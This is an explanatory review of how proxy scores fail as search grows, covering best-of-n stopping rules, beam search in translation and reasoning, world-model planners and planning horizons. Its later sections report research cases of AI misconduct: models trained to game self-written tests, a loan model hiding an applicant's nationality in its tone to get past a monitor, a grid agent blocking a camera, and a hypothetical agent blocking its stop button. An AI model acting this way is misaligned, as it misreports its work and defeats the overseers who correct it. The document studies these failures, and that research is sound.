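Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a rule that needs no true values. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups of scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of n scores lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ above its group's mean. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong answers catch up at about

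$$n^* = e^{r^2/2}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

where $r$ is the gap between the average scores divided by the difference between the spreads. This combination is the exception from the last column of the earlier table, in which the errors are largest on bad answers.

The stopping point is very sensitive to how widely the scores of correct and wrong answers vary. If correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 against 1.5 for wrong answers, the wrong answers catch up at n = 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, they catch up at about n = 3,000.

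The program has no labels showing which answers are correct, so it guesses from their scores. Once it has at least 32 candidates, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the number of candidates has reached the estimated $n^*$.

The test used 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Four reward models have detailed results, and the table gives the share of correct answers for the one that benefited most from early stopping.

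| Problems | n = 32 | n = 8,192 | Up to 8,192, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (average) | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Only those with a decline (chosen cases) | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

On average, drawing more samples helped. The severe decline appears only among the problems that Yano and colleagues selected because accuracy declined on them. On those problems, early stopping recovered less than half of the loss, and always stopping at 32 samples would have done better. With the other three reward models, early stopping left overall accuracy at n = 8,192 almost unchanged. Its more dependable benefit was saving 21% to 32% of the samples.

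In 71% of problems, the correct answers scored higher on average but the wrong answers' scores varied more. The theory predicts that accuracy on such problems eventually declines as n grows. Since overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, many of those declines must occur at larger n, if they occur at all.

Yano and colleagues' rule needs no checked answers for a new problem, and it can stop at a different point for each problem. But it relies on the reward model scoring correct answers higher on average. In 11% of problems, the wrong answers had the higher average score. In most of these, the rule would treat the wrong answers as correct and keep sampling, even though each extra sample made a wrong final answer more likely.

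A check with labelled outcomes would catch a reward model like that, as it did for the Python problems. But someone has to verify answers to similar problems beforehand and hope that the new problems resemble them.

### Robots that choose between movements

A bad choice in chat or mathematics only produces a bad answer, but a robot arm that chooses badly can hit someone's hand. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. The robot's model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short movements. A verifier simulated each one five steps ahead and scored it half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carried out the highest-scoring one and then chose again.

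The researchers deliberately gave the verifier one of three faults. It misjudged object positions, typically by 10 centimetres in each direction, simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or simulated one that responded too strongly. The robot attempted each of 60 tasks ten times. A violation means the robot broke a safety rule, for instance by touching an obstacle, and safe completion means it finished the task without breaking one.

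| Tasks and verifier | n | Safe completion | Violations | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, perfect verifier | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 49.8% | 10.3% to 4.5% | Average |
| All 60, three flawed verifiers pooled | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% | Average |
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% | Chosen case |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% | Chosen case |
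| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% | Chosen case |

On average, more candidates did not make the robots less safe, even with a flawed verifier. Violations fell by 1.2 points, whereas a perfect verifier would have reduced them by 5.8.

The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, and the samples are small. The banana task had ten attempts at each n, so the rise from 40% to 80% is from four violations to eight. When the researchers ran more attempts, the result for the hardest tasks near people held up, with violations rising from 13% to 20%, but the result for the obstacle tasks weakened. In both groups, the verifier's predicted score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so they are poor examples of reward hacking in the strict sense, in which the proxy score rises while true value falls.

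Individual decisions provide better evidence for the mechanism. Across all 40 tasks at the two easier levels, Khattar and colleagues counted how often the chosen movement broke a safety rule after the verifier had predicted it wouldn't. Between n = 5 and n = 75, the count rose from 17 to 50 when the verifier simulated too weak an arm, and from 16 to 42 when it simulated too responsive an arm.

For errors in object positions, the researchers applied a stricter rule that considers only movements the verifier predicts to be safe. The count still rose, from 95 to 161. Part of that increase may have arisen simply because they left out decisions where no movement looked safe and the rule therefore chose nothing. There were 268 such decisions at n = 5 and none at n = 75.

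A filter based on the verifier's own predictions can't remove these choices, because the verifier considers them safe.

### Softer selection

Instead of drawing fewer candidates, a system can be less strict about taking the top one. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates as usual and then picks candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

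At $\lambda = 0$, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the method matches the base policy. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At intermediate values, an overrated candidate is not chosen automatically, because others that score nearly as high also have a good chance.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, after altering the scores so that in the top 5% a higher score meant a lower true value. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection gave roughly 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n. They used the true values to find the best $\lambda$, as HedgeTune requires. When they trained real proxy models and higher scores went with lower true values throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means not selecting at all.

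Soft selection and a limit on n seem to improve results by similar amounts. Across the 65 combinations in the public data, Gui and colleagues gained 0.7 percentage points over best-of-32 with soft selection and 0.9 points with a limit. In the six combinations with bad top scores, both methods gained about 9 points. The limit has the advantage of needing fewer samples, since soft selection still draws all 32.

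Soft selection helped the robots modestly. At n = 75, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier simulated too weak an arm, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it simulated too responsive an arm. Violations fell by a little over two points in both cases. With errors in object positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Each percentage is an average over all 60 tasks, with a margin of error of about three points. Khattar and colleagues tried four settings on those same tasks, and the gains reported here come from favourable ones. No single setting worked best for all three faults.

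They also tried choosing the weights for safety and progress in the verifier's score that gave the best true scores. For errors in object positions, the chosen weight for safety was zero, presumably because the noise had made the safety predictions almost useless. The robots then completed 47.7% of tasks safely, up from 45.5%, but they also broke safety rules in 9.2% of attempts, up from 8.5%.

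## Does searching longer or wider give worse plans?

Best-of-n uses the proxy score once, to choose among finished candidates. Beam search, tree search and planning with a world model also use it during the search, to choose which drafts to develop. An error in the score can therefore steer the search towards plans the base policy would never have written, or remove a good plan before it is complete.

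A wider search considers more candidates at once, and a longer one runs for more rounds before it stops. Each has produced worse plans in some systems but not in others.

### Wider beams and shorter translations

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem early. A neural translation model writes one word at a time, and the score of a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ is the sum of the logarithms of its word probabilities:

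$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

In older statistical systems, a wider beam usually gave better translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that in almost all cases quality fell beyond a certain width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

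A translation's score is the sum of its words' log probabilities, which are negative, so every extra word lowers the score. If a model gives each of the ten words in a good translation a probability of 50%, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the model also gives a 1 in 500 chance to ending before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. A narrow beam search drops the empty translation at the first step because several words are far more probable than stopping.

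Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, removed the limit on search width. Extra words can only lower a translation's score, so their program could drop any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one, which made exact search feasible. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of them. Exact search got 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, while a beam of ten got 30.3. The beam had missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its good results depended on those misses. With a larger model the error was less common, but the empty translation still scored highest for 25.8% of the sentences.

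Most of the damage came from how the score treated length. On the roughly half of the sentences where the test was feasible, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation got 37.9, slightly more than beam search's 37.0. Outside an experiment, nobody knows that length in advance. The usual correction, dividing the score by the number of words, stopped the translations from being too short but left exact search at 36.4. Koehn and Knowles found that the same correction moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 for most language pairs, and quality still dropped at larger widths.

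These experiments varied the width, but in popular software the width also sets the stopping time. A beam search of width $k$ stops once it has $k$ complete translations, and discards whatever is unfinished. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, separated the two settings with a "patience factor" $p$, so that the search stops at $k \cdot p$ complete translations, or ten instead of five when $k = 5$ and $p = 2$. Stopping later improved translation in all eight translation directions they tested, by 0.1 to 0.9 points on the COMET quality measure. For news summaries, stopping earlier helped. Halving the usual number raised the overlap with human summaries by about one point on both datasets, possibly because a summary ought to be short.

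The gains are small, but they show that stopping later can improve translations at a fixed width. A developer who changes the width in such software and sees quality fall can't tell whether the width or the stopping rule caused the drop.

### A planner that finds a good plan and then loses it

The clearest evidence on longer searches comes from robotics. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that use a learned world model, including LeWorldModel and the earlier DINO-WM. The planner gets images of the current situation and the goal. The world model converts images into lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each block of five actions. A plan has five blocks, or 25 actions. Its predicted cost is the distance between the predicted end state and the goal, so a low cost means a high proxy score.

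The standard planner is the cross-entropy method, with the same 30 iterations of 300 plans as in LeWorldModel. It starts with a normal distribution of values for each action and draws the first 300 plans from these distributions. It keeps the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost, resets the distributions to the mean and spread of those 30, and draws the next batch. After the last iteration, it returns the mean of the distributions as its plan.

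The selection compounds quickly. If the new distributions reproduced the 30 kept plans perfectly, the second batch would come from the best 10% of random plans, the third from the best 1%, and the twelfth from the best one in 100 billion. The real fit is much looser, but the method can still reach plans that best-of-n would have no realistic chance of drawing.

Benchmarks usually report whether the robot succeeds in the end, often after planning several times. Tian and colleagues instead ran one search per problem and, after every iteration, executed its current plan in the simulator from the same starting position. This shows whether a search found a working plan and later abandoned it.

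Searching longer gave worse plans on a task called Wall, in which an agent has to get through a door into another room. Plans worked on 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. The success rate fell much less on two other tasks, from 68% to 64% in moving a cube with a robot arm and from 80% to 77% in another two-room task.

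A success rate can hide losses, because a planner may solve new problems while failing ones it had solved earlier. Tian and colleagues therefore counted the problems that a search solved at some iteration but failed at the end, across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some of these combinations use MPPI, which takes a weighted average of all candidates instead of keeping a fixed number.

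| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed at the end | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
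| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. The seven include both planners and all three world models. The measure somewhat overstates losses, because a problem counts as solved even if a plan worked by luck at a single iteration. This may fully explain some of the smaller losses.

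The large loss on Wall came from incorrect position labels in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the labels record only one. The model learned both rates and underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained DINO-WM on corrected labels, the share of problems lost fell from 52% to 5%, and final success rose from 39% to 82%. Wall is therefore an extreme case, but the model's prediction error on held-out data, the usual check of a world model, had looked normal, so a developer would have had no warning.

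As the search continued, the planner relied more on the model's errors. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates was real. At iteration 20, only 44% was, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's mistakes.

### Stopping early or repairing the score

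On Wall, the searches found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, so a planner that stopped at the right iteration each time could have solved 82%. No single stopping point solved more than 56%, because the right one differs from problem to problem.

The world model's own output doesn't reveal that moment. Tian and colleagues tested several scores by how often they rank a working plan above a failing one, where 50% is guessing. Predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on the cube task. Measures of how unusual the predicted end state looks did little better, reaching at most 63%. These scores are weak because the search has already selected plans whose predicted end state looks like the goal. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on the other two tasks.

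Their remedy is a round-trip check, which changes the score and leaves the stopping rule alone. A small extra network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates which action leads from one to the other. If the estimate differs from the action in the plan, the prediction doesn't fit the plan, and the plan gets a penalty. Because there are five actions between predicted states, and many different sets of five lead to the same place, the network estimates only their sum. The new cost of a plan $a$ is

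$$\hat{c}(a) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5} \sum_{t=0}^{4} \left\| g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2$$

where $\hat{c}(a)$ is the old predicted cost, $\hat{z}_t$ a predicted state, $g$ the network's estimate, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the planned actions in block $t$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The check adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time.

| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
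|---|---|---|---|
| 30 iterations | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Stopped at the best iteration | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| 60 iterations | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| 30 iterations, three times as many candidates | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| 30 iterations with the check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| 60 iterations with the check | 65% | 82% | 80% |

On Wall and Cube, repairing the score did far better than stopping early, even though the table favours early stopping by using an iteration chosen after the results were known. The check lets the planner use later iterations to improve the plan, instead of having to skip them to avoid making it worse.

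Searching longer can still give worse plans with the repaired score. On Wall, doubling the number of iterations with the check lowered success from 76% to 65%. The planner was minimising the cost and the penalty together, and presumably found plans that scored well on both but failed. The check also relies on actions that add up within a block. On Reacher, where the actions are forces at a robot's joints, it raised success only from 37% to 41%, although the search there loses nearly half of the problems it solves. For planners that lose few problems, the check did not significantly improve success, and in one case success was 52% with it and 67% without. Tian and colleagues recommend running the test on about 50 problems first and not adding the check to such planners.

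Early stopping also looks better when the agent can plan again. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, and the agent then plans again from wherever the first plan left it. After two plans, success was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. A second attempt is only possible if the first has done no lasting damage.

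Other work on world models mostly finds that long searches are wasteful. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tests a planner that adjusts its actions step by step to reduce the predicted error. The true error of the executed plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), 8 and 30 iterations of the cross-entropy method both achieved 96% success on a block-pushing task. The search effort it selected as sufficient ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full amount across models and tasks, so no single cut would suit them all. In *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), successes fell from 9 to 8 to 7 out of 16 as the number of updates to one planning decision rose from 4 to 8 to 12. Both lost successes came from the same scene, so this is weak support for the paper's title.

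### Verifiers that discard the right path

In language models, beam search over reasoning steps relies on a verifier to judge unfinished solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this kind of search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of verifier. An outcome verifier estimates whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model judges whether each step is correct. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right.

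The table shows how many percentage points the search was ahead of or behind repeated sampling on competition problems with one of the two models. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
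| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search was ahead in every comparison when it produced one solution, but behind in every comparison when it produced 32. It fell furthest behind on hard or unfamiliar problems, even though it used more computation, drawing eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome verifier, the search at some step dropped every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Beam search can't return to partial solutions it has dropped, so it can't recover from this mistake. In the login job, if the verifier scored the first edit of the correct repair too low, the search would lose that repair for good. Soft selection, which Khalaf and colleagues used with best-of-n, increased a good path's chance of surviving by up to about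 12 percentage points.

The search fell behind repeated sampling, but this is a milder failure than the one on Wall, because its coverage still rose as it kept more paths, only more slowly. When Yu and colleagues drew more candidate steps but still kept eight paths, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. Coverage also makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because someone still has to find the right solution among the 32.

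Small errors can also accumulate without any single bad decision. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model should write random strings of the letters A and B. If the verifier overrates every partial string ending in A by 10%, the model writes about 52 As in 100 letters instead of 50, a difference nobody would notice. In 10,000 letters it writes about 5,240 instead of 5,000, which fair random choices would almost never produce. Their remedy lets the model erase its latest choice at random, and they prove that this keeps the inaccuracy from growing with length for a broad class of verifier errors.

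### Do newer verifiers and tree searches show the same pattern?

Results from 2026 only partly repeat the pattern, and they suggest that the quality of the score is the main reason. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with two scores on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One score was perplexity, which reflects the probability the model assigns to its own text and so resembles the old translation score. The other came from a process reward model. The table gives the share of correct answers.

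| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Widening the beam helped all three models when the search used the better score, which came from a process reward model. When it used perplexity, widening the beam helped none of them, and two seem to have got worse, although their results at width 4 have margins of error of about three points. Limited resources kept the tests to widths of 4 or less, so they don't show where the gains from the process reward model would end.

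Dalal and colleagues propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. Like the stopping rule of Yano and colleagues, it estimates when wrong candidates catch up with right ones. If only one candidate is right, it is better than the others by $\Delta$, and every score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, this happens at about

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

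The limit is between two and three candidates when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$ and 91 when $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the verifier permits a much wider search.

The formula doesn't show where searching becomes worse than not searching. At $\hat{n}$ candidates, the right one still wins roughly half the time, while a random pick would find it only once in $\hat{n}$ tries. Normally distributed errors of the same size on right and wrong candidates can't make selection worse than chance. If the losses with perplexity are real, they need another explanation, such as the model assigning higher probability to some wrong steps than to right ones. Dalal and colleagues' practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems and to improve the verifier before widening the beam.

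A search can also rely less on the verifier's exact ranking. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws one candidate step at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on the verifier's scores. It stops drawing candidates for a step once it accepts one. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected candidates, again partly at random. It writes several solutions this way and takes the most common answer. With a newer 7-billion-parameter verifier, the method was more accurate on average than beam search across benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and it generated less text.

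A larger budget can make tree search worse for a reason that has little to do with the verifier. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested a search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 56.0% with a small budget, 56.7% with a medium one and 53.6% with a large one. The search spent most of its visits on a few options selected early and then chose the most visited one, so a larger budget mainly reinforced those early choices.

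They replaced this with a method called sequential halving. With eight options and 24 visits, the search runs three rounds of eight visits. Each round divides its visits equally among the remaining options and then drops the worse half. With the same language model and verifier, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.9% to 58.4% as the budget grew. The old search's decline could therefore be avoided without better scoring or an earlier stop. The language model was Llama 2, from 2023, and the budgets changed the width and depth of the tree as well as the number of visits. The exact budget at which the old search's accuracy began to fall is therefore a poor guide to current systems.

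In a survey of such methods, Wei and colleagues report gains of 10% to 40% from tree search in mathematics and programming, where a program can reliably check the final answer. More search can reduce accuracy when the score is only weakly related to correctness.

Agents that do machine learning research fall between these cases. They write a training program, measure its result on validation data and search for a better one. The program's true value is its result on test data that the agent never sees. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), a longer search increasingly overfits the validation data, and bugs can also inflate the validation score. It cites earlier experiments in which picking the final program by its test score would have raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), best-of-n lost 6.8 points by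 not picking the best program it had found. Both gaps show that the search can find better programs than the one it selects, but not that a longer search ends with a worse program than a shorter one.

More elaborate search has improved these agents' results little so far. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* gave every method 24 hours and found only very small differences between search strategies. In *FML-bench* (2026), an agent that always built on its best program so far nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and the amount of computation was not significantly related to the final result. The simple strategy worked well where improvements were easy to find, while broader searches worked better where improvements were rare. An agent that started with the simple strategy and broadened its search when progress stalled did better than all six other agents.

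## Is it safer to look a few steps ahead or many?

The planning horizon is how far into the future a planner looks. It is set separately from the number of iterations, so a planner can run for more iterations without looking any further ahead, and designers can change the horizon without changing anything else in the search.

Whether a short horizon is safer depends on what is likely to go wrong. If the planner's goal is flawed, a short horizon limits how elaborate its plans for that goal can become. But if the goal is fine and the surroundings are dangerous, a planner with a short horizon can miss a danger until it is too late to do anything about it.

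### What a short-sighted planner has no reason to do

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines a "short time horizon agent". The agent runs indefinitely, but it plans in a world model that ends after N steps, so nothing later can affect its choice. After each action, it plans N steps ahead again. Holtman is mainly concerned with goals that people specify slightly wrong, and less with agents that mispredict what their actions will do.

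In the paper's example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips might threaten people to make them help, and might calculate that threats work better if it first blocks access to its own stop button. Blocking the button makes no paperclips itself and helps only later, so a planner whose horizon ends before then has no reason to do it.

Holtman sees two benefits in having an agent plan only N steps ahead. The agent never invests in new capabilities that take more than N steps to become worthwhile, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in how the reward function values the far future also have no immediate effect on safety, because the agent doesn't plan that far ahead.

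An invented example shows how much depends on N. An agent earns one point per step. It could instead spend $k$ steps acquiring something, such as more computing power, that multiplies its later earnings by $m$. Over N steps it earns $N$ points without the investment and $m(N-k)$ with it, so investing pays only if

$$N > \frac{mk}{m-1}$$

If the investment takes three steps and doubles the agent's earnings, it is worthwhile only with a horizon of seven steps or more. If it multiplies earnings by ten, a horizon of four is enough. The horizon therefore has to be shorter than the quickest profitable investment, and a more capable agent may find quicker ones. The length of a step matters too, because an agent that can write and run a whole program as one action can do in one step what would take another agent fifty.

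Holtman also mentions that human opponents could exploit the agent's short-sightedness in an all-out fight. Holtman lists this among the safety features because it would help people regain control. But anyone could exploit the same weakness, including a criminal trying to get past an agent that guards a computer network.

### Limiting what training rewards

Any tendency a language model has to plan ahead comes from training, not from an N that a designer sets. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions, and each action also gets credit for the rewards that come after it. Training can therefore reinforce a first step that achieves nothing by itself but sets up a high reward later.

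Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Ordinary training picks the action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximises only

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

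where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer does the looking ahead, so the model learns long-term plans only if they make sense to the overseer.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an exploit depends on two or more steps, each necessary but not enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

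Their first experiment resembles the login job. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. In the login job, an agent could write ten correct tests that each check that a wrong password is refused, and then pass them all with code that refuses everyone.

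Ordinary training taught the model tricks of this sort, such as writing tests that all have the same right answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the new method, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on those tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the choice of tests. The models tried the trick under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

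The effect may not be the same size in normal use. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement through training.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

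Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone. For two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's sceptically. The monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of 1 under both kinds of training, so a developer watching only the monitor would have seen no problem. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The other model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

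The third experiment varied the horizon directly, in a simple grid world. The agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent earns a point for each block and loses 0.01 points for each step. If it first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole and score for both.

When the overseer's approval was accurate, training with a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour, while training with a long horizon produced agents that blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents no longer solved the task reliably with a one-step horizon and needed a longer one. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to solve the task but too short to make blocking the camera worthwhile. In a realistic task, nobody would know in advance which horizons meet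 both conditions, or whether any do.

Overseers also have to judge whether a step looks sensible without using its actual results. In one test, the researchers let a frozen copy of the loan model finish each task and used the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to hide the nationality in its tone again, this time for the frozen copy to pick up. But overseers who can't use actual results will find it harder to correct their own mistakes.

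The method doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still hard-code the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

The method prevents good surprises as well as bad ones. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it beforehand. Rejecting such a move in Go would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the score might be wrong, however, an overseer often can't tell a brilliant move from one that exploits the error. Farquhar and colleagues thought this trade-off was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed the method for much more capable ones.

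### Short searches with long-term aims

Holtman's agent has a limit on how far ahead it plans at run time, while the training method limits which behaviour gets reinforced. Imposing one of these limits does not impose the other.

A model trained one step at a time can still plan many steps ahead when it runs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs. Their method removes a training incentive to learn multi-step exploits, but a model that picked up unwanted goals in some other way could still pursue them over many steps.

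Equally, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can serve long-term aims. *HaM-World* (2026), a world model for simulated robots, plans six steps ahead by default and picks the actions that maximise

$$\hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} \hat{r}_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat{V}$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, $\hat{r}_0, \hat{r}_1, \ldots$ are the predicted rewards at each step, and $\hat{V}$ is a learned estimate of the total reward after the plan ends. If gathering resources raised that estimate, the planner would gather them, however short its horizon. Holtman's agent has no such term. A developer who shortens a search but keeps the final estimate reduces computation without getting the safety benefits Holtman describes.

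### Dangers beyond the horizon

The case for looking further ahead comes mostly from robotics, where the usual worry is an accident. A car that checks only the next tenth of a second can get too close to a wall to stop in time.

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, a safety filter for agents that are still learning. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the filter uses a learned model to check whether some series of follow-up actions would keep the agent safe for the next H steps, even if every prediction is off by the largest expected error. If not, the filter substitutes the most similar action that passes.

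One of their examples shows why H matters. A car travels at a speed of 0.9, and the limit is 1. Each step, accelerating by $a$ adds $0.1a$ to the speed, and an unpredictable error adds up to 0.01. Suppose the car can accelerate or coast, but not brake. To stay within the limit for H steps in the worst case, it needs

$$0.9 + 0.1a + 0.01H \le 1$$

even if it coasts after the first step. Anderson and colleagues work this out for two steps, and the same arithmetic gives the other rows.

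| Steps the filter looks ahead | Highest acceleration it allows now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | No action passes |

With a horizon of one, the car may accelerate so hard that a small error on the next step takes it over the limit. With a horizon of ten, it may not accelerate at all. With a horizon of eleven, the filter rejects everything, although the car is in no immediate danger and the errors would rarely all push in the same direction.

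Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments that counted safety violations during training on ten simulated control tasks. A horizon of one step was generally unsafe because the agent could easily reach a situation with no safe action left. In a task with an obstacle, violations decreased as the horizon grew. But in adaptive cruise control and two other tasks, they rose again at very long horizons, because the model's errors accumulated until sometimes no action passed the check. A simple backup controller then took over, but it couldn't always keep the agent safe. A horizon of five steps worked well in most of the tasks.

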